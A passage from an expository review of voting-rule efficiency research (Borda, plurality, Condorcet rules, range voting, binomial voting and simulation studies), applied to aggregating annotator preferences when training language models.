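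The case for majority also depends on independence, because independence implies that people on each side care equally on average. If 60% of annotators prefer a response by 0.1 and the other 40% prefer its rival by 1, majority picks the response whose welfare is lower by 0.34. With many voters, Weber's model almost never produces such a population. It almost always produces near-ties. With 10,000 voters and two options, the standard deviation of an option's vote share is half a percentage point. Gonczarowski and colleagues acknowledge that in reality some options are inherently stronger than others and that utilities are correlated.

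### The best rule for a known distribution

With three or more options, the choice of rule matters, and the form of the best rule depends on whether utilities are independent. A positional rule gives an option a fixed number of points for each place in a voter's ranking, as plurality and Borda do. Weber found that Borda comes close to the maximum for uniform utilities when there are many options. Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, prove that for any number of voters, the best ordinal rule is positional if all utilities are independent draws from one continuous distribution with a finite mean. The theorem of Boutilier and colleagues extends this to cases where each voter's utilities for different options are correlated.

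Apesteguia and colleagues count places from the bottom. With k options, the points for place t are

S_t = (E[U₍t₎] − E[U₍1₎]) / (E[U₍k₎] − E[U₍1₎]),

where U₍t₎ is the t-th lowest of k draws. The points are therefore the expected utilities by place, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Where voters' utilities are correlated, as in spatial electorates, the theorem no longer applies, because other people's rankings then carry information about how much a given voter values an option.

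The shape of the utility distribution determines how many points the best rule gives each place. If high utilities are more common than low ones, a voter's top options tend to be close in value, so the largest differences in points are among the lower places. If low utilities are more common, the largest differences are among the top places, as in plurality. If utilities cluster in the middle, the largest differences are at both ends of the ranking, and if utilities cluster at the extremes, the largest differences are in the middle of the ranking.

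The correlation described above gives the effectiveness of any positional rule for any such distribution. The next table lists these values for ten options, with voters breaking ties at random. It includes binomial voting, which Gonczarowski and colleagues designed for use when the distribution is unknown.

| Distribution of utilities | Plurality | Borda | Binomial voting | Best positional rule |
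|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 49.8% | 95.3% | 92.8% | 95.3% |
| Exponential | 67.8% | 82.6% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 35.1% | 82.6% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| 1 with probability 1%, otherwise 0 | 30.2% | 16.4% | 13.1% | 30.3% |

Borda beats plurality in the first three populations but not in the last. When utilities are 0 or 1, plurality does better if the probability of a 1 is below about 17.5%. If a voter values at most one option, only first place carries information, and Borda adds noise by counting the order of the other nine, which are worth nothing to the voter. Weber calls Borda "markedly more effective" than plurality in the abstract, but this conclusion depends on utilities being uniformly distributed as well as independent.

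It also depends on selecting the option with the most points. Armstrong and Mattei prove that if a rule instead picks the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to points, plurality is the best positional rule for every distribution that treats the options alike and has independent voters. Plurality then chooses a random voter's favourite. Under Borda, the same lottery often picks options that voters ranked in the middle, and with independent voters, other voters' utilities don't make up for this. However, in Armstrong and Mattei's simulations, these lotteries gain much less over a random pick than rules that select the top scorer.

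### Why average distortion can grow with the number of options

The last row of the table is a mild version of a population in which every ordinal rule does badly. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) keeps Weber's assumption that all utilities are independent draws from one distribution. It takes the ratio of the expected welfare of the best option to the expected welfare of the option a rule selects, and defines the rule's average distortion as the highest value of this ratio over a family of distributions. For the family in which every utility is 0 or 1, it proves that the average distortion of every ordinal rule grows at least in proportion to m. A random pick has an average distortion of at most m, so no ordinal rule improves on it by more than a constant factor.

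Their proof sets the probability of a 1 at 1/(nm), with n at least 6m · ln m:

1. There are nm utilities, so on average one of them is a 1. The probability that there is at least one is above 63%, so the best option's expected total utility is at least 0.63.
2. Nearly all voters are indifferent and rank the options at random. A voter who cares about one option puts it first, but this ballot looks like any other.
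3. An average option is first on n/m ballots, and even the plurality winner is first on no more than 3n/m in expectation. The chance that the winner's first places include the ballot that matters is therefore at most about 3/m.
4. After a small allowance for lower places, the expected total utility of any rule's choice is at most 4/m. The ratio is therefore at least about 0.16m, or 16 with 100 options.

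Weber's result that the Borda rule approaches 100% as options are added differs from Caragiannis and Fehrs's result mainly because the utilities are distributed differently. Weber keeps the distribution fixed, so with enough options each utility can be estimated quite precisely from a voter's ranking. In Caragiannis and Fehrs's population, the probability that a utility is 1 shrinks as options and voters are added, so even a voter's first-ranked option has an expected utility of only about 1/n.

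Changing the measure would not reverse either result. Caragiannis and Fehrs point out that with uniform utilities, even a random pick has an average distortion of at most 2. For any fixed distribution with a positive mean and finite variance, distortion approaches 1 for every rule as voters are added, because the options' average utilities converge. In Caragiannis and Fehrs's own population with 100 options, every ordinal rule captures less than 5% of the possible gain over a random pick, so rules would also do badly on a measure like Weber's. The measure matters more for comparing rules under uniform utilities. With 100 voters and ten options, distortion is about 1.04 for plurality and 1.004 for Borda, so both look nearly perfect. Effectiveness separates them clearly.

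A little information about strength of preference removes the problem for 0/1 utilities. Caragiannis and Fehrs consider rules in which each voter also reports the value of one option, whose place in the voter's ranking depends on how common 1s are. When 1s are rare, voters report the value of their favourite. The rule then counts only the voters who answer 1, and its average distortion is at most 27 for any number of voters and options. Feedback collection could similarly have each annotator rate one response in addition to ranking them all.

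### Binomial voting

Caragiannis and Fehrs's rule has to know the distribution to choose its question, and the best positional rule has to know it to set its points. Binomial voting needs neither knowledge of the distribution nor any questions. An option in kth place from the top gets

C(m, k) + C(m, k + 1) + … + C(m, m)

points, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. Divided by 2^m, this is the probability that at least k of m fair coin flips come up heads. It is also the expected utility of a voter's kth choice if utilities are 0 or 1 with equal probability, which is why binomial voting is the best rule in the third row of the table. With three options the points are 7, 4 and 1, which is equivalent to Borda. With ten, rescaled to run from 1 to 0, they are 1, 0.99, 0.95, 0.83, 0.62, 0.38, 0.17, 0.05, 0.01 and 0, so the rule mostly distinguishes the top half from the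 bottom half.

Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that if utilities lie between 0 and 1 and have median ν, binomial voting achieves at least ν/2 of the highest expected welfare any rule could achieve. This holds for every set of rankings, with the average taken only over the utilities consistent with them. Each draw is at least ν with probability at least 1/2, so a voter's kth choice has an expected utility of at least ν times the coin-flip probability. These probabilities average 1/2 over all places, and the winner does at least as well as the average option, so its expected welfare is at least ν/2. Since no option can have a welfare above 1, this is at least ν/2 of the highest expected welfare.

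The guarantee is weak, because a random pick also meets it. The expected welfare of a random pick is the mean of the distribution, which is at least ν/2 because at least half of all draws are ν or more. For uniform utilities, the guarantee is 25%, while a random pick achieves at least 50%. Weber's measure avoids this problem by subtracting the welfare of a random pick. The better evidence for binomial voting is its effectiveness in the first three rows of the table, which is 0 to 11 percentage points below that of the best positional rule.

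This guarantee is consistent with Caragiannis and Fehrs's result, because when 1s are rare the median is zero and binomial voting guarantees nothing. Gonczarowski and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee a fixed share of the best expected welfare for all distributions between 0 and 1. Their proof uses two 0/1 distributions with slightly different probabilities of a 1, and a set of rankings for which no option does well under both. They find that Borda is nearly optimal for all distributions sufficiently close to uniform, but the best rule for some other distributions can fail badly after an arbitrarily small change to the distribution.

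They also give an example in which the loss measure alone changes which rule is best. Instead of the ratio of two averages, they compute the ratio of achieved to best welfare in each population and average those ratios. Before rescaling, utilities in the example are 1, n or, very rarely, n⁴m. The largest value dominates expected welfare, so the rule that maximises expected welfare picks the option with the most first places. In nearly every population, however, nobody has that utility, and an option that every voter ranks second has at least m/5 times as much welfare as the one with the most first places. The average ratio therefore favours the option that everyone ranks second. If the utility distribution stays fixed as the number of voters grows, the rule that maximises expected welfare is also nearly the best by average ratio.

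## Spatial and survey-based utilities in six simulated electorates

People who agree about one option often agree about others, but independent draws leave out such patterns. *A Pragmatic Method for Evaluating Election Schemes through Simulation* (Bordley, 1983) let voters' utilities correlate. According to *Efficiency Comparisons of Voting Systems with Strategic Voting* (Hayes, 1987), Bordley split the voters into two equal groups and varied the correlation between the groups' utilities from 1 (complete agreement) to −1 (complete opposition). In general, Borda came first, approval second and plurality third, though approval came close to Borda when there were many voters per option. *A precise method for evaluating election schemes* (Bordley, 1985) used better measures and placed Copeland's rule between Borda and approval. Nearly every rule did well when utilities were highly correlated.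 In a polarised society, every rule except Borda did worse than a serial dictatorship, which lets one voter decide and consults others only to break ties.

*A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (Merrill, 1984) added spatial models. Each voter and each option is a point in a space whose dimensions represent issues, and a voter's utility for an option falls as the distance between them grows. Merrill drew the points from normal distributions and varied the number of issues and the spread of the options. The table shows some of Merrill's efficiencies for five options, as reprinted in Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems*. Efficiency is the share of the possible gain over a random choice that a rule achieves. Black's rule picks the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other head to head, and uses Borda if there is none.

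| Rule | Independent utilities | Options as spread out as voters, 2 issues | Same, 4 issues | Options half as spread out, 2 issues | Same, 4 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 95% | 98% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Black | 93% | 98% | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| Approval | 90% | 97% | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| Instant runoff | 82% | 91% | 98% | 52% | 82% |
| Plurality | 70% | 74% | 93% | 22% | 52% |

Merrill ranks the rules in the same order as Bordley, but the gaps depend heavily on the model. Borda leads approval by five points with independent utilities and by one in the spatial columns. Plurality scores between 93% and 22%, and falls to −1%, slightly worse than choosing at random, if voters' positions on the two issues are also correlated. It does badly when the options cluster near the centre because the most central ones split the nearby voters, while an option at the edge of the cluster collects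 everyone on its side. This is strong evidence against plurality. Pooling all labels (Borda) and taking majorities first (a Condorcet rule) differ by two points in one column and at most one in the others.

### Fifty-four rules on six sources of utilities

*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) tested far more rules on a wider range of populations. It simulated elections with three options, using utilities from six sources.

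| Source | Where the utilities come from | Elections |
|---|---|---|
| German survey | Ratings of politicians in 610 Politbarometer surveys, 1977 to 2008 | 126,637 |
| US survey | Ratings of politicians from 0 to 100 in the American National Election Studies, ten election years from 1972 to 2008 | 847 |
| Eight-dimensional space | Minus the distance between voter and option | 30,000 |
| One-dimensional space | The same, on a line | 30,000 |
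| Impartial culture | Independent normal draws | 30,000 |
| Impartial anonymous culture | Every division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely; normal draws then supply utilities that fit each voter's ranking | 30,000 |

The last four sources have 99 voters per election. The researchers treated every set of three politicians in a survey as an election among the respondents who had rated all three. The median German survey had 1,012 respondents and 11 politicians, which makes 165 elections.

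Efficiency here is the share of elections in which honest voting elects the option with the highest total utility, so it counts failures without measuring their size. The study also reports resistance to strategy, the share of elections in which no group of voters could get a winner they all prefer by changing their ballots. Some of the results for the German survey follow.

| Rule | Efficiency | Resistance to strategy |
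|---|---|---|
| Range voting, raw ratings | 1.0000 | 0.1814 |
| Range voting, rescaled ratings | 0.9550 | 0.7029 |
| Borda | 0.9542 | 0.6226 |
| Approval | 0.9537 | 0.7188 |
| Black | 0.9524 | 0.7692 |
| Minimax | 0.9519 | 0.8461 |
| Condorcet-Hare | 0.9516 | 0.9804 |
| Instant runoff | 0.9445 | 0.9804 |
| Plurality | 0.9027 | 0.7749 |
| Random dictator | 0.5181 | 1.0000 |

Range voting is another name for score averaging. Minimax picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is narrowest. Condorcet-Hare picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and the instant-runoff winner otherwise. Random dictator elects the favourite of one randomly chosen voter.

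Random dictator's score shows how easy these elections are. It equals the average share of first places that the best option holds, so the best of the three politicians was on average the favourite of 52% of respondents. Most sensible rules elect an option with that much support. With independent utilities and a large electorate, each option would be the favourite of close to a third. The German elections also nearly always had a Condorcet winner, which 29 of the 54 rules always elect if there is one. The efficiencies of these 29 rules range from 0.9515 to 0.9535.

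### Raw and rescaled ratings

Raw range voting scores 1.0000 by construction, as raw averaging did in the worked example. In the survey-based electorates, the survey ratings are both the ballots and the utilities. In the four mathematical models, the researchers convert utilities to ratings with the same linear formula for every voter, which also guarantees a score of 1.0000.

Rescaling the ratings removes each voter's general level of generosity, which doesn't matter because adding the same amount to all of a voter's ratings never changes which total is highest. It also removes the distance between the voter's best and worst options, which is how much the voter has at stake. Treating everyone's stakes as equal changes the winner in 4.5% of the German elections.

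Borda also ignores whether a voter's middle option is closer to the top or the bottom, but this adds only another 0.0008 to its shortfall. Nearly all of the shortfall in these data therefore comes from ignoring that some voters have more at stake than others. If the same were true of annotators, asking each of them how far apart they consider the three responses they ranked would add little to the ranking. Information about how much one annotator cares compared with another would be more useful, but it is much harder to collect.

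### Why Condorcet rules win on a line

In the one-dimensional model, every positional rule, including Borda, scored below the Condorcet rules. Green-Armytage and colleagues found the same when they measured average utility instead of counting successes. The theorem of Apesteguia and colleagues that some positional rule is best assumes independent utilities, so these results don't contradict it.

Suppose, for example, that annotators disagree only about how long a response should be. Their ideal lengths follow a normal distribution, and each annotator's utility for a response is minus the distance between its length and their ideal. Response A is 0.2 standard deviations below the median ideal, B is 0.3 above it and C is 1 above it. The annotators rank the responses as follows.

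| Ranking | Share of annotators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 52.0% |
| B, A, C | 13.5% |
| B, C, A | 8.7% |
| C, B, A | 25.8% |

A beats B by 52 to 48 and C by 66 to 34, so pairwise majority picks A. A also has the highest welfare, since its average distance from the annotators' ideals is 0.814, compared with 0.834 for B and 1.167 for C. But Borda picks B, with a score of 0.611 against 0.588 for A. Nobody ranks B last, because it lies between the other two, while a third of annotators rank A last. Moving C far enough to the right would make Borda pick A, even if A and B stayed the same.

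If voters are spread symmetrically along a line, the Condorcet winner is the option closest to the median voter, and that option also has the smallest average distance to voters. Borda's choice depends on where the other options are, and it misses the Condorcet winner more often when there are more options. *In Silico Voting Experiments* (Laslier, 2010) found that in one-dimensional elections with 11 voters, Borda elected the Condorcet winner 87% of the time with three options, 78% with five and 62% with fifteen.

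Green-Armytage and colleagues regard the one-dimensional model as unrealistic for elections to office, because it implies that at most two candidates are ever anyone's last choice. They accept it for choices along a scale, such as how much to spend on a project. Response length is such a choice, and Zhang and colleagues found that it contributed to about 40% of the disagreements they examined. For prompts where people disagree mainly about length, the one-dimensional result may be more relevant, and it favours taking majorities before fitting a reward model.

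The difference may matter little, though. In the length example, Borda's choice loses only 0.02 in welfare, compared with a gap of 0.35 between the best and worst responses.

### The claim of robustness

Green-Armytage and colleagues call their results "highly robust across data-generating processes". For efficiency, they support this with correlations between the sources across all 54 rules. The German scores have these correlations with the others:

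| Source | Correlation with German efficiency scores |
|---|---|
| Eight-dimensional space | 0.987 |
| US survey | 0.946 |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 0.862 |
| Impartial culture | 0.841 |
| One-dimensional space | 0.589 |

The researchers treat the last two sources as outliers. They argue that the first four are probably closer to real elections, partly because impartial culture implies near-ties that are rare in real elections.

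However, even a correlation of 0.987 is very weak evidence that two sources rank the good rules in the same order. Random dictator alone accounts for about 90% of the variance in the 54 German scores, and most of the rest comes from raw range voting and the positional rules furthest from Borda. Suppose a seventh source gave the same scores as the German survey, except that the scores of the 45 rules between 0.94 and 0.96 were reflected around their average, reversing their order. Borda would then be near the bottom of that group and instant runoff near the top, but the correlation with the German scores would be 0.998, and still 0.97 without random dictator.

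The correlations do support the finding that random dictator, plurality and anti-plurality (which elects the option with the fewest last places) are inefficient in most kinds of population. To find out whether Borda or a Condorcet rule is better, one has to compare their scores directly. In five of the six sources a positional rule has the highest efficiency of any rule that uses rankings, which sounds like strong support for Borda or something close to it, but much of this support is weak:

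- The two culture models favour Borda by construction, just as independent uniform utilities do, because the expected values of three ranked normal draws are also equally spaced.
- In the US survey, a positional rule ties with an elimination rule and a Condorcet rule.
- In the German survey, Borda leads minimax by 0.0023, or about 290 elections out of 126,637.

The German lead is also less certain than it looks given the number of elections, because elections from one survey share the same respondents and politicians. The researchers' formula for confidence intervals treats each election as a separate draw, which gives about ±0.0012 for a score near 0.95. In a survey with 11 politicians, each pair appears together in nine elections, so one close pair can produce several disagreements between the rules. Surveys with many politicians also dominate the total, since a survey with 21 politicians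 yields 1,330 elections and one with four yields only four. Resampling whole surveys would give a more reliable interval.

In the eight-dimensional model, the ranking of the rules depends on the number of voters. With 99 voters, a positional rule leads. In an unlimited electorate drawn from the same distribution, the option nearest the centre wins every head-to-head contest and has the highest welfare, so Condorcet rules always choose the best option. Borda still fails to do so for some arrangements, such as three options close to a line and spaced like the responses in the length example. With enough voters, the Condorcet rules must therefore overtake Borda. Green-Armytage and colleagues report that larger electorates had only a modest effect in preliminary runs, but a modest effect can reorder rules with similar scores.

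None of the six sources is polarised by design, although disagreement between opposed groups is a common reason for wanting a better rule. Bordley's results suggest that polarisation matters, and in *A statistical model for Condorcet efficiency based on simulation*, Merrill (1985) expected many rules to elect the Condorcet winner less often in polarised societies.

### Survey ratings as utilities

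Before the German study, *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures* (Merrill and Tideman, 1991) used American survey ratings from 1972 to 1984 as utilities. It compared approval voting, under several assumptions about whom voters approve, with a procedure that looks for a Condorcet winner. The two gave very similar average utilities, and plurality voting gave a significantly lower one. The study used 96 elections, far fewer than the German study, but its results are consistent with the German ones.

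The main advantage of such data is that real people supply the pattern of agreement and disagreement, so a researcher doesn't have to decide how many issues there are or how strongly tastes correlate. Respondents also have no obvious reason to misreport, since their ratings don't elect anyone. Green-Armytage and colleagues admit they don't know how comparable the ratings are between people, but point out that the mathematical models also rest on assumptions nobody can check.

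This is a fair defence of using surveys alongside other sources, but it doesn't settle what the ratings measure. One respondent may rate politicians 90, 50 and 10 and another 60, 50 and 40 because the first cares more about politics, or only because the second avoids the ends of scales. If the difference is only in how they use the scale, the rescaled ratings might be the better measure of utility. In the German results, raw and rescaled range voting elect the same politician in 95.5% of elections. If the rescaled ratings were the utilities, the two rules would therefore swap scores on the same data, with rescaled range voting at 1.0000 and raw range voting at 0.9550. If the ratings reflected both how much respondents care and how they use the scale, both rules would score below 1.

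Respondents can skip politicians they don't know, and each election includes only people who rated all three candidates. This selection effect makes the simulated electorate better informed about the candidates than the public is, and possibly more interested in them.

Researchers could apply the method to language models by having many people each rate several responses to the same prompt, then deriving comparisons from the ratings, as Brodkey and colleagues did with coffee. HelpSteer2 is less suitable because it has only a few annotators per response, and its filtering removed much of the disagreement such a study would need.

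### Strategic reporting

All the efficiencies above assume honest ballots, and the resistance scores indicate how often voters have an incentive to misreport. In the German survey, some group could have gained by misreporting in 82% of elections under raw range voting, 38% under Borda and 2% under Condorcet-Hare. Green-Armytage and colleagues recommend Condorcet-Hare because it resists misreporting much better than Borda and its efficiency is only 0.0026 lower.

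Range voting is vulnerable because honest ratings rarely use the whole scale, which leaves voters room to exaggerate. If everyone stretches their ratings to the ends of the scale, the result is rescaled range voting, and efficiency falls to 0.9550. If everyone gives each option either the top or the bottom mark, the result resembles approval voting, with an efficiency of 0.9537. Universal exaggeration is therefore not disastrous in these data. The larger danger is that some people exaggerate and others don't. In model 1 of the worked example with 100 annotators, 55 have utilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 for A, B and C, and the other 45 have 0, 0.9 and 0.5. Honest raw ratings select B. If the 55 rate A at 1 and the others at 0 while the 45 stay honest, A wins with an average of 0.55 to B's 0.405, and the welfare loss is 0.35.

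The same 55 can manipulate Borda by moving B, their second choice, to last place. A then wins with a Borda score of 0.55, against 0.5 for C and 0.45 for B. The 45 can counter by ranking C first, ahead of their favourite, B. This raises C's score to 0.725, so C wins. The 45 prefer C to A, but C has the lowest welfare of the three responses, and all 100 annotators prefer B to it.

With more options, this strategy can make Borda elect very poor ones. Laslier simulated 11 voters who share one correct ranking of 15 options but make mistakes when comparing them. Honest Borda voting elected an option with an average true rank of 1.10, where 1 is the best. Laslier then let all voters respond to the announced scores by ranking the strongest rivals low and filling the middle places with options that seemed unable to win. Those options collected points from everyone, and the average rank of the winner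 became 14.41, almost the worst possible. Further rounds of responses gave averages between 1.54 and 5.35. Under approval voting, the corresponding averages stayed between 1.24 and 1.47. Laslier notes that the extreme result depends on all voters reacting at once to the same information, and that the effect does not appear in studies with only three options. The German study had only three, so its resistance score for Borda may be too favourable for larger sets of responses.

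Hayes measured the welfare effect in small groups by letting voters adjust their ballots until none could gain from a further change. With three fully informed voters and four options, efficiency was 89.1% for approval, 88.0% for Borda and 87.9% for plurality. Under honest voting, Borda is clearly first and plurality is well behind. As the groups grew, Borda regained its lead over approval, and plurality fell back towards its level under honest voting.

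These strategies require information about how other people are voting, and an annotator who labels a few pairs and never sees anyone else's answers has little of it. Green-Armytage and colleagues consider range voting attractive where honesty is a safe assumption, as among friends choosing a restaurant. That assumption is less safe for organised users who know that their ratings will shape a model's behaviour. Exaggerating a rating takes much less coordination than manipulating Borda, because giving the favourite the top mark and its main rival the bottom one never makes the rival more likely to win.

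## Bayesian regret and voter satisfaction efficiency

Score averaging owes much of its reputation to a simulation by the mathematician Warren Smith, who calls it range voting. In *Range voting*, Smith (2000) compared about 30 rules in 144 settings, and range voting had the lowest welfare loss in every setting, with both honest and strategic voters. In 2017 the statistician Jameson Quinn published results from a simulator that also measures welfare loss, and range voting did not come first.

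Smith's measure, Bayesian regret, is the expected difference in total utility between the best option and the winner. It equals expected welfare loss multiplied by the number of voters. Quinn's measure, voter satisfaction efficiency, is one minus the ratio of a rule's regret to the regret of a random winner. This is efficiency computed by averaging before dividing. Within any one setting, the two measures rank rules identically, so the disagreement must come from the simulated voters.

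### Smith's settings and results

The 144 settings combine six electorate sizes from 5 to 200, two to five options, and six utility generators. One generator draws independent uniform utilities, as Weber did, and another draws independent normal ones. The other four use one to four issues. Each voter and option has a position between −1 and 1 on every issue. A voter's utility for an option is the voter's position times the option's position, summed over the issues, plus a random term.

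In *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*, Shentrup converted two of these settings, both with five options, to efficiencies. The Condorcet rule here elects the option whose head-to-head defeats have the smallest total margin.

| Rule | Independent utilities, honest | Independent utilities, strategic | Two issues, honest | Two issues, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 96.7% | 79.0% | 94.7% | 77.0% |
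| Borda | 91.3% | 53.3% | 90.0% | 51.8% |
| Approval | 86.3% | 79.0% | 83.5% | 77.0% |
| Condorcet | 85.2% | 42.6% | 85.4% | 41.3% |
| Instant runoff | 78.5% | 39.1% | 76.3% | 39.2% |
| Plurality | 67.6% | 39.1% | 62.3% | 39.2% |

Smith also reran the 200-voter elections with voters who misjudge their own utilities. In one run, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.99, more than three times that of the uniform utilities. With five options, honest range voting then had an efficiency of 26%, Borda 25%, the Condorcet rule 24% and plurality 19%. Range voting was still first, but with errors this large, the choice among the top three rules hardly matters.

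### How utilities become ratings

Smith's honest range voters rescale their ratings before submitting them. Range voting would be guaranteed zero regret if they submitted raw ratings, but it loses that guarantee with rescaled ones. With two options, rescaling makes range voting equivalent to a majority vote, and it has the same regret as the other rules under honest voting.

Range voting still has a built-in advantage after rescaling when utilities are independent and uniform. Once a voter's highest and lowest utilities are fixed, the others are uniformly distributed between them, however far apart the two are. The rescaled ratings therefore carry no information about how much the voter has at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best estimate of the utility behind a rating r is a + b·r, with the same a and b for every voter. With five options, for example, a is 1/6 and b is 2/3. The option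 with the highest total rating therefore always has the highest total estimated utility. It follows from the assumed distribution, without running a simulation, that no rule using only rankings or rescaled ratings can have higher expected welfare than honest range voting.

When utilities are normally distributed, the best rule divides each voter's utilities by their standard deviation. Range voting divides them by their range instead, which produces similar ratings, so it is close to the best possible rule of this kind.

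*STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* (Wolk, Quinn and Ogren, 2023) describes a later version of Quinn's simulator. In STAR voting, people give each option zero to five stars, and the same ballots then decide a majority runoff between the two options with the most stars. Honest STAR voters also rescale their utilities to fill the scale. Since both simulators use rescaled ratings, the conversion probably doesn't explain why score averaging lost its lead.

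### Quinn's results and clustered voters

Quinn (2018), in *A voting theory primer for rationalists*, ranks four rules in the same order as Smith: score averaging first, then approval, instant runoff and plurality. But score averaging was no longer the undisputed best, because rules that resist strategy better could beat it. Quinn ranks rules that elect the option with the highest median rating below most other rules, and Borda lower still. Among Smith's honest voters, however, Borda came second to range voting in both settings in the table.

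In *Voter Satisfaction Efficiency*, a discussion on a voting reform mailing list, Kearns (2017) noted that Schulze's method, a Condorcet rule, did extremely well in Quinn's simulations and asked why the results differed so much from Smith's. Quinn replied that the new simulator had more realistic voters, used simulated polls to pick the frontrunners, gave voters different strategies under some rules, reported results by type of election, and included elections in which only one side votes strategically.

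Quinn said that one of Smith's voter models put all options close to a tie, which inflates the number of majority cycles, while the other produced almost no cycles. His description of the second model fits models in which utility falls with distance, like Merrill's, better than it fits the generators of 2000. In the 2000 generators, voters' positions are spread evenly around zero on every issue, so an option loses as much utility among voters on one side as it gains among those on the other. All options have the same expected average utility in all six generators. With 50 voters and two issues, the best of five options beats a random one by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

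Quinn's simulated voters form clusters instead. In the version that Wolk and colleagues describe, the program gives issues different weights and sorts them into groups. Economic questions might form one group, for example, and foreign policy another. Within each group of issues, the program assigns voters to clusters of varying size, then draws each voter's position from a normal distribution around the cluster's centre. Two voters can share a cluster on one group of issues but not on another. This allows options of unequal appeal and camps with opposed views. Quinn put the frequency of majority cycles at about 2%.

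In 10,000 simulated electorates with six options and 5,001 voters each, Wolk and colleagues found the highest efficiencies for STAR and a Condorcet rule based on minimax. They found "broadly similar" results when they varied the number of options and the accuracy of the polls, and when they replaced the clusters with independent utilities or with two or three ordinary issue dimensions. Varying several kinds of assumption is a better check than adding more settings of one kind. However, the seven rules whose voters they describe don't include plain score averaging or Borda, so we can't tell from this check whether score averaging lost its lead because voters were clustered.

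Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Wolk directs the Equal Vote Coalition, which campaigns for STAR, and Smith co-founded the Center for Range Voting in 2005, according to Electowiki's article *Warren Smith*. According to a paper Quinn co-authored, Quinn had hoped to find support for median-based rules, which did not win.

### Who the frontrunners are

The strategic columns in Smith's table depend on the assumption that polls name the first two options as frontrunners, regardless of their utilities. Under most of the ranking rules, a strategic voter ranks their preferred frontrunner first and the other last. One frontrunner then has more than half of the first places, unless the two tie. Smith proved that plurality, instant runoff, Copeland's rule and several others all elect that frontrunner in a large electorate.

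This amounts to a majority vote between two options picked at random, whatever the rule. Weber's formulas show that majority voting between two options captures 81.65% of the possible gain in a large electorate with uniform utilities. The expected maximum of two standard normal draws is 0.56, against 1.16 for five, so the efficiency is 0.8165 × 0.56/1.16, or about 40%, close to the 39% in the table. If the frontrunners were always the two best options, even a coin toss between them would achieve 71%. The ranking rules' low scores are therefore due more to how the frontrunners were chosen than to the rules themselves.

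Strategic range voters in the same elections give the top score to every option they value above the average of their values for the two frontrunners, and the bottom score to the rest. Their ballots still contain honest information about all five options, which is why range voting performs so well with strategic voters.

The efficiency of a single rule can also vary greatly with the strategy voters use. Shentrup's 53% for Borda with independent utilities is for voters who use the poll to decide how to rank every option. If they put one frontrunner first and the other last but rank the rest honestly, Smith's regrets imply an efficiency of only 20%.

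Quinn (2017), in *Simplified VSE graph*, called the arbitrary choice of frontrunners a mistake. Quinn's simulator runs a poll with honest votes, adds random noise to the totals and takes the top two as frontrunners, so they are usually among the best-placed options. Strategic voting then helps approval voting considerably, because the poll works like a first round and the vote like a runoff. In Smith's table, by contrast, strategy lowers approval voting's efficiency from 86% to 79%.

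In the same discussion, Smith replied that real frontrunners often owe their position to fame, money or a party label. He also pointed out that Quinn's method produces arbitrary frontrunners when the noise is very large, and that choosing frontrunners arbitrarily avoids having to define a poll for each kind of ballot. He conceded that an intermediate amount of noise would in principle be better, but doubted that the gain was worth the complications.

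The results for honest voters are more relevant to human feedback, because annotators who judge responses separately have no polls to react to. In those results, there is less evidence that the two simulators disagree about score averaging, since Quinn attributes its loss of first place to strategic voting.

### Counting settings

Smith's 144 settings are less varied than their number suggests. In 36 of them there are only two options, so honest range voting can only tie. Smith used six electorate sizes, but size barely affects the comparison. With four options and independent uniform utilities, honest plurality has between 5.66 and 5.84 times the regret of range voting at every size. Excluding the two-option settings and ignoring electorate size leaves 18 combinations of utility generator and number of options.

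The six generators also belong to one family. With no issues, only the uniform random term remains. Smith notes that the utilities approach independent normal draws as the number of issues grows. In this family, no option has an advantage before the voters are drawn, and at one end of the family, rescaled score averaging is the best available rule by construction. Smith averaged at least 666,666 elections for each regret figure in the main runs, but that precision can't make up for the narrow choice of models.

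A different model can reverse the result even with honest voters. In the earlier example of response length, A and B are close to the median ideal length and C is well above it. Pairwise majority picks A, the best response. If the annotators rescale their utilities to run from 0 to 1, the mean ratings are 0.59 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.30 for C, so score averaging picks B, as Borda does. Nearly everyone who prefers A ranks C last, and because C is so far from their ideal length, their rescaled ratings for B are high. In a large population of this kind, pairwise majority always picks the best response, so score averaging can at most tie. The loss is small, but a study that included such populations would be unlikely to find score averaging best in every setting.

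*Ants, Bees, and Computers agree Range Voting is best single-winner system* (Smith, 2007) described range voting as "robustly" having the least regret across many models. But Smith has also reported a "continuum model" in which Condorcet rules are provably better than range voting in the limit, and warned that such results depend sensitively on how the model is defined.

### Smith's case for simulated voters

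*Why we can't use humans to measure Bayesian Regret of election methods*, on Smith's website, responds to the objection that simulated voters are unrealistic. It concedes that they are only as good as the models behind them, and recommends programming many models with many parameters so that at least some are realistic. Range voting had performed best in all 720 tried by then. Sceptics can replace the utility generators, and Shentrup invites them to add their own to the code.

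The invitation matters more than the count, because one generator built on a different assumption tests the conclusion better than hundreds of variations on the old one. Quinn in effect accepted it, but changed the voters, the polls and some of the strategies together, so the two sets of results don't show how much each change mattered. In the discussion that Kearns began, Smith wished that both would extend their programs to reproduce each other's results, but doubted that it would happen.

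Smith objects on the website to using human subjects for two reasons. The first is that utility has no agreed unit and people may lie about their utilities or not know them. The second is that real elections are too rare and expensive to supply enough data. The first objection applies to annotators as much as to voters, but the second carries less weight for language models, since developers already collect judgments in large numbers.

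## Distributional preference learning on a population with known utilities

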